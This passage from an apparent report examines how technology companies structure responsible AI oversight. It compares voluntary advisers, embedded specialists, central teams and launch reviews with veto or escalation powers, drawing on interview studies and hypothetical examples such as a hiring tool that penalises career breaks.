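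Hospitals have a similar problem with their ethics consultants, who have long advised staff on request. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* (Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of staff at a Californian hospital system whose consultants were on call day and night. Of the physicians who replied, 92% had met an ethical dilemma while caring for a patient, but only 51% had ever asked for a consultation. Among the physicians who had never asked, 41% said they had never felt the need, and a third did not know about the service. Only 35% of nurses had ever asked. Among those who hadn't, 17% of nurses and 3% of physicians said one reason was that the physician in charge would not agree.

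Some of the physicians who felt no need were surely right, but a physician who failed to recognize a dilemma would also have felt no need. Only 10% of physicians and 5.5% of nurses answered the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in ethics than their colleagues, so the true share who ask may be lower.

### What the advisers see and deliver

Once a product team has asked for help, the advisers depend on it for access. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams had not provided a test connection that behaved like the public version of their system, so the only way to audit it properly was to write scripts that collected its output from outside. Other advisers found that nobody fully understood a model because the people who built it had left. In such cases, a product team may be unable to show the advisers what they need even if it is hiding nothing.

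*Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists how these teams are meant to help: they advise on problems in training data, choose ways to make a trained model fairer, and judge whether a model is explainable enough for its purpose. The product team usually gets an analysis, a metric or a list of recommended changes.

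Advisers may also hand over a toolkit, which lets a few specialists help many product teams. One of Ali's interviewees said that engineers who received a fairness toolkit asked him what the passing mark was, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which people misused such tools. Some tried to remove bias against women by deleting the sex column from the data, although a model can often infer sex from other information. Others ran all the toolkit's fairness metrics without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

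Ahlawat and colleagues found that advisers had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem takes little effort from the product team, whereas fixing it may compete with the team's other goals. Many advisers also admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. That makes it hard for them to learn which findings lead to changes or whether a risk they reported is still in the product.

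### Who controls the time and money

Ali and colleagues found that companies often set no money aside for fixes such as relabeling data, so advisers had to ask product managers to pay for them out of project budgets. Sam, a former adviser, said the product teams she worked with were friendly but would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Company leaders had set the launch dates with investors' expectations in mind.

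Late requests make the shortage of time worse. Gabriel, an adviser with a background in philosophy, thought most of the anger at his recommendations would disappear if product teams came to him earlier, and wondered why they came so late. A scientist interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues joined a high-priority project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist lacked influence even though the company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures.

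Product managers also have to meet numerical targets. Many technology companies choose a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge teams by what they contribute to it. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged. His group had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving certain features alone than by slowing them down. This meant predicting harms with data systems that weren't built for the purpose. He saw no evidence strong enough during his internship, and without it the company continued to put engagement first. The burden of proof fell on the advisers, since the product team did not have to show that a feature was safe.

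Companies reorganize often. James, for example, had three bosses in three months. With each reorganization, advisers may lose the people who told them about new projects or remembered what earlier advisers had tried. This probably hurts an advisory team more than a gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper would lose the same contacts but still receive projects under the launch rules.

Objecting can also be bad for an adviser's career. Dave started the AI ethics work at his previous company but left because he expected to be the one who had to tell a product team to abandon a launch, with nobody protecting him. Sam said that calling loudly for more brakes was risky because the process had no place for it. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said the people most committed to the work often belonged to marginalized groups. Some of the hostility she met reminded her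 of racist and misogynist internet forums, yet she felt obliged to answer diplomatically. Advisers in this position may leave some risks unraised, although the study can't show how often.

Companies have made responsible AI work more formal since 2022, and some recent studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues describe product teams that consider bias while they are still defining the problem. But studies from 2024 and 2025 describe product teams whose schedules left practitioners time only for superficial checks. Companies seem to have improved their procedures more than they have changed who controls the schedule.

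### Do the willing teams have the safer projects?

Advisers with limited time tend to spend it where they are welcome. Those who spoke to Ali and colleagues worked closely with product staff who cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. Ahlawat and colleagues heard that the people who opened their products to advisers often had a personal interest in ethics or fairness. One advocate interviewed for *RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) found it draining to work with people who didn't care and came to focus mainly on those who did.

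Helping the product teams that welcome advice is a sensible way for one adviser to spend a week, but it may give the whole advisory team a misleading picture of the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 projects, each with its own product team, and 40 of those teams welcome advice. Four of their projects have an unreported risk, as do 18 of the other 60. The advisers see 40% of the projects, but even if they overlook nothing, they find only 4 of the 22 risks, or 18%. Since one in ten of the projects they see has an unreported risk, they might also guess that the company has ten such risks in all, less than half the true number.

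The interviews are good evidence that a product team's attitude affects whether it gets advice. They only suggest that the projects advisers don't see are more dangerous, because none of these researchers examined the projects of teams that stayed away. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analyze more than 70 voluntary ethics workshops held at Google between 2019 and 2025 in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, but say they have no data on teams that declined. Siva's case fits the theory but is a single example.

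The projects that teams ask for help with could also be the riskier ones. A product team may ask because its project is worrying, and a team that never asks may be building something harmless. Advisers also get involved without a request from the product team. Some of the advisers interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately sought out products with many users, and companies called others in during crises. A company could find out whether it is missing riskier projects by having its advisers examine a random sample of those whose teams never asked.

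There is firmer evidence that timing affects what advisers miss. Lange and colleagues found that even interested teams tended to postpone taking part when a major launch was near or resources were short. Advisers may therefore be absent when a team is deciding which problems to leave for later.

### The case for advice without authority

The workshops at Google also show what a voluntary service can do well. A facilitator first asked the person who had requested the workshop about the project and why the team wanted help. The facilitators then wrote a story about how people might use the technology in the future. Team members played the parts of users, regulators or people trying to misuse the technology, discussed the problems that came up, and turned their conclusions into commitments. They could also ask whether the project was worth pursuing.

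The organizers kept the workshops voluntary because they thought compulsion would make people defensive. Even volunteers sometimes asked, "Are you going to block us for saying this?" Participants who saw ethics as an obstacle had often just been through mandatory training or a disappointing ethics review. In one workshop, a senior manager dominated the discussion and the junior staff said very little. The facilitators had everyone write down their thoughts before speaking, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged the manager's statements. A reviewer who read only documents approved by that manager would probably not have learned of those concerns.

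Workshops that ended in a general discussion usually had little lasting effect. Workshops had a lasting effect when participants wrote specific commitments into their team's goals or product requirements, where colleagues would see them again. Six of the seven researchers work at Google or used to, and they were studying their own program without a formal measure of results. People plausibly spoke more freely because attendance was voluntary, but the study can't establish this because it had no compulsory workshops for comparison.

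Advisers without power to block a launch may also find it easier to get invited early. Ali's interviewees had their best experiences when they joined at the idea stage, while a product's direction was still open. There is also a reasonable argument for leaving the final decision to the product team, which must weigh fairness against cost and usefulness. Many of the advisers Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed accepted this. One was frustrated by the compromises product teams made for speed but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to benefit its users.

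A central team can also spread scarce expertise across a company. Some of those advisers had built fairness measures into the system their company used to compare versions of its products, so engineers saw them without asking. Others had built filters for harmful content that any product team could use. This is presumably cheaper than placing a specialist in every product group, though these studies don't measure the cost. Services that depend on live sessions reach far fewer projects. The 70 Google workshops drew about 1,000 participants over seven years, which is about ten workshops a year at one of the world's largest technology companies.

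### Can persuasion replace authority?

Advisers who can't order changes have to argue for them. Duran and colleagues interviewed 22 people who described themselves as advocates for responsible AI, 16 of whom worked at the same large technology company as two of the researchers. Only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Six others trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the remaining eight spoke up when the subject arose in their work.

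The researchers identified 14 strategies that these advocates used to address five recurring problems. Colleagues had not heard of responsible AI, did not see how it applied to their product, regarded its advocates as opponents, could not tell which risks a product had, or did not know how to fix them.

One advocate told product teams that expected a fight, "I'm not here to block you." Others avoided the term "responsible AI" and talked about good design instead, or asked a team to imagine that three things had gone wrong a year from now. One made a table for executives of 50 responsible AI practices, all marked red at the lowest level, which prompted them to ask how to reach the next level. Another pointed out to a product team that its decision to keep AI away from confidential emails was already a safeguard, which made the work seem less foreign. Practitioners interviewed for *Investigating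 Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) similarly "piggybacked" on initiatives their companies already supported.

Some of these methods could help advocates uncover unreported risks as well as win arguments, because people who imagine a product failing may think of dangers they had missed. The methods can also backfire. When one advocate presented a fairness goal to an executive as something customers wanted, the executive took it as an accusation that the technology was racist. Duran and colleagues relied on the advocates' own accounts and did not measure whether any strategy worked.

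Persuasion is hard to test unless an adviser asks a product team to make a real sacrifice and has no rule, law or senior ally to call on. Clear examples of advisers succeeding in that position are hard to find. Some successes probably required little sacrifice. Dave told Ali and colleagues that product teams often feared fairness work would make their models less accurate, but in his experience it did not. In other cases, advisers relied on someone else's authority. An adviser in the Ahlawat study said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of executive disagreement. Some of the advocates in the Duran study could point to a review committee that could stop a launch, even if they preferred not to mention it.

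The closest thing to a test comes from an adviser on a generative AI product, also in the Ahlawat study. The advisers wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them, but the product team thought that allowing them would help sell the product. After some argument, the product team kept allowing them but accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system. Persuasion achieved something, but not on the point where safety and sales conflicted most. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when a fix would badly hurt a product and there was no legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

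Ahlawat and colleagues found that some advisers narrowed their requests in advance because they expected product teams to refuse. An adviser who does this may recognize a risk and never raise it, which leaves the company no better informed than if the product team had kept quiet.

Ali concludes in the Stanford HAI article that advisers need some formal authority, because a product team can ignore someone who approaches it as an equal. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, adds that regulation could push company leaders to prioritize ethics and could protect the people who do this work. Authority would help most with risks that advisers have already found. Even with the power to demand any change, the fairness team at Siva's company would have missed the problems in his products unless he had to submit the products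 to it.

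## What do safety staff inside product groups see?

Instead of waiting for directors like Siva to ask for help, a company can place a responsible AI specialist in their part of the business. She would attend planning meetings and see test results as they came in, so she could look for problems before anyone suspected them. She would probably also work for Siva or someone who worked for him.

Some risks are visible only to people who work closely with a product team. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 people at the large technology company where the researchers worked (five of the six list Google as their employer). They asked how work on generative AI affected people with disabilities. One data scientist had found that some of the recorded speech he or she was analyzing was unintelligible. A coworker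 said it most likely came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this or had a plan for such recordings, so the data scientist left them out. Anyone who read only the finished analysis might never learn that the product could fail those users. A responsible AI engineer working alongside the data scientist could have asked about the missing recordings.

### Four forms of embedding

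Companies embed people in at least four ways. They may give a product group permanent responsible AI staff, as Microsoft did when it moved ethics specialists into product teams. They may lend the group someone from a central team for one project. They may appoint champions who do responsible AI work alongside their ordinary jobs. Or they may keep a central team that sets the rules and has a representative in each business unit.

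How freely these people can object depends largely on who controls their careers. Published descriptions of these arrangements tend to list duties and leave out pay and promotion, so the answers in the table are inferences from the usual reporting lines.

| | Who sets the person's goals? | Who decides pay and promotion? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff in a product group | The product group's managers | The same managers |
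| Temporary placement | The central team and the product group, by agreement | The central team's manager, who may ask the product group for its opinion |
| Part-time champion | The manager of the champion's main job, with extra duties from the central team | The manager of the main job |
| Local representative of a central team | The central team for responsible AI work, the business unit for any other work | Whichever of the two employs the representative |

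In the hiring example, a permanent engineer would see the chart about career breaks but answer to the head of hiring products. Someone on loan could take it to a manager elsewhere, if they were still with the group when the data scientist made the chart. A champion might be a designer in the group who spends one afternoon a week on responsible AI and never opens the channel where the chart appeared. A local representative might have to cover payroll and training software as well as hiring.

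Champions are probably the cheapest of the four. O'Brien, Sweetman and two colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, describe the company's program in *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI* (2020). Champions there took on the role alongside full-time jobs because they were interested in the subject or already led in it. They explained the company's principles to colleagues, helped them follow the required practices, warned leaders about possible harm and escalated sensitive uses of AI. A champion in a sales team, for instance, would look at what prospective customers wanted to do with the technology. Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, defines the role in nearly the same words. Its representative on an expert panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review said the central team should help business units appoint champions and see that they are properly trained. If the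 units do the appointing, a manager who dislikes objections can choose someone who seldom makes them.

A champion's annual review also mostly covers her main job, so a day spent on a suspicious chart may not count towards it. Companies can use champions to replace specialists as well as to support them. A volunteer interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said their company had laid off a senior full-time ethics employee and informally asked the volunteer to carry on some of the work.

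Still, an insider with no formal role can sometimes do a lot. A design manager interviewed by Moharana and colleagues noticed that the requirements document for a new AI product didn't mention accessibility. She added it, borrowed testers from another team and reminded everyone about it for six months, until the company found money for more accessibility work. She thought people "were just tired of me banging on about accessibility all the time." An outside adviser would probably not have seen the requirements document that early, but the product got this attention only because one employee was willing to keep pressing her colleagues.

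There is some evidence that people who work on products pass cases on to reviewers. Microsoft carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Members of its internal responsible AI community who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the cases, or roughly 135. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of these cases would have reached the reviewers anyway, or how many similar ones nobody submitted.

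### What closeness reveals

The best evidence on working near product teams comes from 26 interviews that Ahlawat and colleagues held at eight companies between February and July 2023. Ten participants were product or project managers, nine were engineers and four were researchers. Twenty-one worked full time, and the other five were contractors or volunteers. Half came from social media companies and half from companies that sell to other businesses. Some worked on central teams and others inside product or engineering divisions, but the study does not compare the two groups.

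Some of the teams sat in the groups that ran the company's machine-learning infrastructure or built its internal tools. This let them see more of what product teams were planning and set their own quarterly goals according to how risky those plans were. The study cites eight participants on this point. Seeing the plans gives them an advantage over teams that have to choose their projects from whoever answers their messages.

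But safety staff inside a product group tend not to have access beyond that group. The participant who complained that product teams sometimes kept launch dates secret worked inside a machine-learning product organization. Generative AI makes this worse, because one group often builds a product on a model that another group trained. A data scientist in the Moharana study worked on such a product and wondered who would be responsible if the underlying model produced skewed images. The design manager recalled her software team and a hardware team passing an accessibility problem back and forth "like a hot potato." A specialist embedded in either team would have seen the problem, but might not have seen enough of the other team's work to find the cause.

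Placements also varied a great deal. The applied scientist in the Ahlawat study described an experiment with embedding in which no two placements had the same structure, and the team joined projects at different stages and with different access. Someone who joins while a group is choosing its data can ask why it left some people out, but someone who joins shortly before launch sees a trained model and a list of deadlines. This variation makes it hard to say how well "embedding" works, even within one company.

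To make these relationships less haphazard, some teams named a point person for each product team, wrote agreements on how the two sides would work together, and set joint key performance indicators (KPIs), which are numerical targets for judging progress. Participants said this got product teams to engage more consistently. Deng and colleagues also found studies in which practitioners' own KPIs included good documentation, which motivated them to keep up this laborious work.

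A shared target gives a product manager a reason to respond to the specialist, but its effect depends heavily on what it measures. A group can meet a target for running fairness tests without changing its product. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest the more demanding measure of how often a company approves a product change even though it pushes a bias metric past its threshold. This would count the risks that staff found and managers accepted, which a tally of completed tests would leave out.

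### Finding problems without being able to fix them

Even staff who worked close to the product could usually measure problems but often could not fix them. Participant numbers in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues show that the scientist whose placements kept changing also heard "It doesn't matter what you find" before a launch, had to test a product from the outside, and lost the argument over restricting a generative AI product. The researchers don't say which of these things happened during embedded placements. Still, this scientist had closer access than many advisers get, yet had trouble seeing the product and even more trouble changing it.

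Other participants described the same difference. One had helped build a fairness metric into the company's testing system, but said that "having people take action on it is another" matter. Another had learned to focus on fixes that would still work late in development instead of asking for new data. In the Moharana study, an engineer found that an early model over-represented wheelchair users and people with cerebral palsy when it depicted disability. He had enough access to trace this to particular training data, but he never tried to change the data because doing so was complicated.

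Participants working on generative AI at different companies also said that their companies had already known about some of the problems that dominated the news after a launch, but had not prioritized fixing them.

There is still a case for having responsible AI staff inside a product team when it chooses a fix. The scientist thought product teams would pick a "band-aid" nine times out of ten when responsible AI staff weren't involved. Before public demonstrations of new products at one company, somebody hurriedly added a blocklist, which stops a system from using certain words, and it broke other systems. Participants sometimes had to rebuild fixes that product teams made without consulting them. An embedded engineer could at least have explained beforehand what would go wrong.

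### "Minimum viable ethics"

Software companies often launch a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that customers will use, and improve it later. Ahlawat and colleagues coined "minimum viable ethics" for the narrow range of ethics work that survives in such companies. Participants in their study could usually get support if a risk might break a law, make the product worse for its users or cause a public scandal, but they had trouble getting it for other risks.

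Safety staff achieved a good deal within that range. Some companies had whole teams that documented models to comply with legislation or made ad delivery fairer. Staff could argue for reducing false or abusive output from language models on the grounds that customers would be more willing to use the product. Product teams cooperated more during elections and unrest, and one engineer's emergency measure for sensitive content became a lasting project.

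Risks that affected few users or didn't threaten revenue got much less support. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team doubted that this "little sliver of content" would help it meet its main targets. Several participants regretted that their teams' goals had become mostly about legal compliance, at the expense of explaining models and giving users more control. One said the team was now doing the right thing for the company but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products."

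Measures of product quality can also be misleading. A company can reduce offensive output by blocking words for certain identities, but this also erases the people those words describe. At one social media company, executives wanted to cut civic and political content across the board so that users would have more fun. An information integrity team objected that some of this content was valuable to society.

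An embedded engineer in the hiring group would face the same limits. She could probably get the company to take the penalty for career breaks seriously as sex discrimination, because its lawyers would worry about it. But the law might not protect men who had spent a year looking for work in a recession, and they aren't the company's customers. After the company refused a few times to act on such cases, she might stop raising them, even though she was the person best placed to notice them.

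### Do embedded staff come to share the product team's view?

Embedding therefore adds a step between recognizing a risk and getting somebody to act on it, because the person who sees the risk has to be willing to raise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedded engineer recognizes 80% of the risks in her group's products but raises only half of those, so her managers hear about 40%. An outside reviewer who recognizes 45% and has no reason to keep quiet would report all of them. The embedded engineer would report more than the reviewer only if she raised more than about 56% of the risks she recognized.

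She might not, for several reasons. She works to the same launch date as everyone else, and her manager wants to meet it. She would be delaying the work of her colleagues, who are perhaps also her friends. Sitting near her manager may also make it harder to object. One engineer pressed his concern more easily once he worked remotely.

A safety specialist inside a product group may also be isolated. Deng and colleagues report that people learn much of this work on the job, from mentors and others who do it, and a lone specialist has fewer such people around. They can be hard to find elsewhere in the company. The design manager in the Moharana study found an accessibility expert on a related project, then lost that contact because of a reorganization and layoffs. A product manager with more than ten years at the company remembered central experts who held office hours, but thought tools and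 templates had since replaced them. None of these studies measured whether isolated specialists miss more risks or raise fewer.

The evidence that embedded staff adopt the product team's outlook is thin. Ahlawat and colleagues cite eight participants who equated ethical AI with accuracy or a consistent user experience, apparently from conviction rather than as a tactic. One approved of marketing a new technology as experimental because this left "room for it to mess up" and made it easier to release. Nine participants thought their main contribution was accurate analysis and that they lacked the background to decide on trade-offs. The scientist with the changing placements was also the one who disliked product managers' compromises but thought the managers should decide.

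These opinions come from a single interview with each person. Nobody asked the participants what they thought before they took the job, and people who believe that good ethics makes good products may be more likely to apply. Some had probably just accepted that they had no authority.

The participant numbers allow a rough check. Three of the eight people cited on the benefits of seeing product plans are also cited as equating ethics with product quality, compared with five of the other 18 participants. The sample is too small for this difference to mean anything, and some participants may be missing from a list only because the subject never came up. No study appears to have run a proper test, which would ask the same staff to judge a set of risks before a placement and again a year later.

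Safety staff outside the product team can also miss problems. One safety analyst involved in reviews at the company that Moharana and colleagues studied said their tests covered gender, race and religion, "but we never focused on disability." Another, looking at a system for detecting people in images, found a gap only because that analyst thought to ask whether the product team had tested it on people with bodily differences. The team had tested for gender, skin tone and age, and seemed confused by the question.

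### A company with more than 50 business units

Local staff can also see a risk and deal with it without telling anyone else. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, describe a multinational company with more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other sectors. They don't name it, but five of the nine researchers work for the luxury goods group LVMH, and the other four are at Stanford. Each unit had its own data systems and chose which AI to build and use.

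The company asked for the assessment, which ran from June 2024 to May 2025, and chose the algorithms to examine, giving priority to risky or widely used ones such as product recommendations and sales forecasts. The researchers interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents, but don't report how many people they interviewed. They had no access to code or data, so they could report how employees described their practices and what the documents recorded, but could not tell whether any unit's algorithms were fair.

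A charter of responsible AI principles formally covered every unit, but the company was still working out how to check compliance. The central guidance's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local champions. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others looked only at performance. Staff who wanted to apply the principles often couldn't find out which measures suited their product.

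There was often no single route for escalating a high-risk project. When something went wrong after launch, a unit might handle it without telling the rest of the company. This matters because units had developed more than half of the AI systems jointly with the parent company, so a flaw in one unit's system could easily exist in another's. Suppose ten units use the same recommendation model, and each gets three complaints a month that it steers customers with foreign names toward cheaper goods. A unit might dismiss three complaints as noise, but a central team that saw all 30 would probably investigate.

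Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a structure with three layers. The parent company would set minimum standards, including common documentation and a checklist for spotting high-risk uses. A central team would supply tools, training and advice. The units would apply all this to their own products, monitor them and report incidents. The researchers recommend that the parent company focus more on knowing where its units use AI than on controlling them. They also found that people were more open when an assessment was presented as a chance to learn rather than an audit. The proposal fits the problems they found, but they haven't tested whether it would uncover more risks.

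### The argument for a central team

Of the 12 experts on a panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review, 11 also favored combining a central team with local responsibility, although only half agreed that companies should centralize the management of responsible AI. The 11 wanted one team to set standards and answer for the whole company, and expected this to make coordination easier. Intel, for example, has a central council that reviews projects throughout their development, and one of its researchers thought a network of champions in the business units should complement it. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralizing. She argued that sending every project through the same process works badly for complex ones, and that responsible AI should involve everyone who develops a system.

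A central team can also be too far from the product. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* warns that companies too often put this work in compliance, privacy or risk departments, which tend to get involved after the main product decisions are made. The article on the expert panel adds that a team whose job covers every use of AI may become a bottleneck, while one that covers only official AI projects may miss risks elsewhere. If the company doesn't spell out what the team may decide, the team will have responsibility without authority.

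For unreported risks, the best argument for a mixture of models is that it would give an embedded specialist somewhere to take a concern that her managers had dismissed. This works only if the central team has a say in her pay and promotion, or can at least protect her from retaliation. With that backing, the embedded engineer could escalate the career-break penalty without asking the head of hiring products for permission, even if he had told her it could wait for version two. The central team's powers in a release review would determine whether it could delay the launch.

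An embedded specialist who relies on a manager outside her group could lose that manager in the next reorganization. A researcher in the Moharana study said technology companies "pendulum swing" between central and distributed responsibility. The researcher's own company had broken up part of its central team and set up "little mini versions" of it inside individual products.

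## What changes when reviewers can block a launch?

Under the gatekeeper model, responsible AI staff no longer depend on a product group's managers to act on what they find. To put off the question of career breaks until version two, the head of hiring products would have to convince the reviewers or get an executive to overrule them. How much this helps depends on how the company designs its review.

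### The parts of a release review

A review needs a trigger, an event that obliges a product team to submit. A rule that covered only new products would miss the ranking model that the hiring group retrains a year later, and might miss a launch that the group calls a pilot. Some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied partly closed this gap by requiring documents when a product team released a version to a different audience. Reviewers also need a way to notice launches that nobody submitted. Several participants were working on inventories of their company's models, which recorded the data behind each model, where the company used it and who owned it.

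A company with hundreds of launches can't study each one closely, so it has to sort them by risk. In the Ahlawat study, formal release reviews were especially common for products that legal and policy staff had flagged as high-risk. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how US regulation sorts medical devices by intended use, with tongue depressors in the lowest class and deep brain implants in the highest. By the same logic, an algorithm may need little scrutiny if it identifies cats and a great deal if it identifies tumors. But a company has to sort products before it knows much about them, probably using the product team's own short description. If the hiring group described its tool as "productivity software for recruiters", the tool might get the quick review.

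The product team then submits its documents. Participants in the Ahlawat study listed risk or impact assessments, measurements of performance and fairness, and comparisons with benchmarks. They said senior leaders seemed to read these in detail, asked about the criteria behind an evaluation and flagged data that looked cherry-picked. But reviewers can only question what the documents contain. To find the career-break penalty, they would probably have to run the model on applications of their own choosing. Without a working copy of the product, they may seldom find a reason to block it.

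Reviewers can approve a product, approve it with conditions, delay it until the team fixes something, or refuse it. Those in the Ahlawat study insisted on essential changes before release but gave lower priority to fixes that would take longer. Some negotiated a schedule of fixes over several releases. Such a schedule can be reasonable, but after the launch the product team no longer needs anything from the reviewers. A condition such as "remove the career-break penalty within three months" needs a named person to carry it out and a reviewer who can switch the feature off if that person misses the deadline.

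Somebody may be able to overrule the reviewers. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), which advises makers of medical AI, recommends a formal, documented meeting where everyone involved reaches a consensus on whether the product is good enough. If it isn't, they set new measures and repeat the assessment. The meeting should include leaders with executive authority, among them whoever weighs the algorithm's risks against the needs of the business. Their presence makes the decision binding but also gives a say to people who may badly want the launch. At most of the 12 AI developers assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

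### Veto, delay and escalation

People sometimes call any power to hold up a launch a veto, but companies can give reviewers three quite different powers.

| Power | What happens if reviewers object and no executive steps in? | Who has to ask an executive for help? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal veto | The product does not launch | The product manager |
| Power to delay | The product launches when the delay runs out | The reviewers, before the delay runs out |
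| Right to escalate | The product launches on schedule | The reviewers, before the launch date |

Executives are busy and seldom know a product well, so what happens if they do nothing matters a lot. Under a formal veto, the product manager has to ask a vice president to overrule a safety objection, perhaps in writing. If reviewers can only escalate, a reviewer has to interrupt the same vice president and ask her to disappoint a colleague. The vice president may stop listening to a reviewer who does this every month.

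Reviewers' formal power to block a launch can differ from their actual power. A four-week hold works like a veto if a hiring tool has to be ready for a trade show in three weeks. A formal veto has little effect if the vice president overrules it whenever a product manager asks. According to a participant in the Ahlawat study, a lawyer could override any number of unhappy executives. That power came from regulation, regardless of the launch rules.

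### The demand for a veto

Responsible AI staff wanted a binding review when few companies had one. In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs. Several companies had set up a full-time team only after volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Some of these volunteers had risked their careers. To get attention in meetings, staff asked what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. When asked to imagine an ideal future, most interviewees wanted companies to require a responsible AI review and report before releasing new features.

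The researchers then presented their early findings at a machine-learning conference workshop, where thirteen groups of four to six people discussed a fictional AI company with the problems the interviewees had described. Several groups said the company should first ask whether an AI system was appropriate at all, and must stop work if it wasn't. They wanted people at many levels to have a veto that no other consideration could overrule, including individual employees with whistleblower protection, internal committees drawn from several disciplines, and outside investors and board members.

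These were untested wishes from people who had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI. The groups were right to ask early whether a product should exist, since a review just before launch is a bad time to raise the question. A veto that nobody can overrule is harder to defend if many people hold one. Suppose ten people can each stop a product, and each wrongly objects to 2% of harmless products, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them stops a given harmless product is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. But if each notices a given serious flaw 10% of the time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. A company could keep most of this benefit by letting any of them pause a launch and having a small committee decide whether the pause stands.

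*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto with similar limits, though its purpose is to block military uses of AI research. The veto would apply only when a case crossed thresholds set in advance. A group would decide, the other side could appeal, and objectors would be protected from retaliation.

The argument for a veto uses a simple model in which responsibility is spread over a chain of *n* actors, such as researchers, universities and funders. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*, where α is the chance that one actor coordinates with the next. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the share is about 13%. When the model includes a veto, it sets the share at 100%, so the improvement is an assumption. The figure should be much lower for a veto that executives often overrule, but nobody has measured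 it.

### An internal audit, step by step

Reviewers also need a way to find a product's problems. Raji and colleagues, eight of whom were at Google, describe a procedure for employees to audit their own company's AI before launch. They illustrate it with a fictional consulting firm with two clients. One wants photo booths that take a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

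The audit begins with scoping, when the auditors hardly touch the system. The product team gives them its requirements and confirms which principles it has to follow. The auditors study the intended uses, look for similar products elsewhere, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The worst result for the photo booth seems to be an annoyed customer, whereas a mistake by the abuse tool may lead to a child's death or the needless separation of a family.

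In the mapping stage, the auditors work out who built what and how the parts fit together. They interview the engineers and ask what the team's measurements leave out. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail so testers know where to look first. They might realize that the photo booth will work badly for some autistic people and for people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

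Next, the auditors collect documents and check them against a list. The product team should supply a model card, which describes how it built a model, what the model is for and how well it performs for different groups. It should also supply a datasheet, which explains where the data came from. In the photo-booth example, about 78% of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger. If documents are missing, the auditors may write them or make the product team write them, although this could produce a template that a team fills in only afterward.

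The auditors then test the system by trying to make it fail. They might give the abuse tool varied family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. They rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is.

In the final stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The photo-booth team might train its model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The firm might stall or cancel the abuse tool. The auditors keep all the documents in one file so someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

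Auditors who followed this procedure would have at least two chances to find the career-break penalty. The data scientist might mention her chart in an interview, and the auditors could test the tool on invented applicants who differed only in their career breaks. They would also need a lot of time. Raji and colleagues approvingly describe the process as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

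Raji and colleagues use two hypothetical cases, so they explain how to run an audit without showing how much one would find. They do not say which systems a company should audit. Their auditors inform the launch decision but cannot make it. The auditors also work for the same company as the people they audit, and Raji and colleagues accept that this makes independence hard.

Auditors also need to know when a result is bad enough to stop a launch. Engineers will want to know how close a model's error rates for different groups have to be, but Raji and colleagues only suggest that companies develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, based on interviews with 24 practitioners, also found that companies lacked standards for showing whether a model was performing responsibly. This may be changing. Deng and colleagues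 cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which leading firms require AI tools to meet specific risk thresholds before deployment. With a threshold, a reviewer can point to a rule instead of defending a personal judgment to someone with a launch date to meet. But a threshold that compares error rates for men and women would not measure how a model treats people who have taken career breaks.

### Adding questions to an existing review

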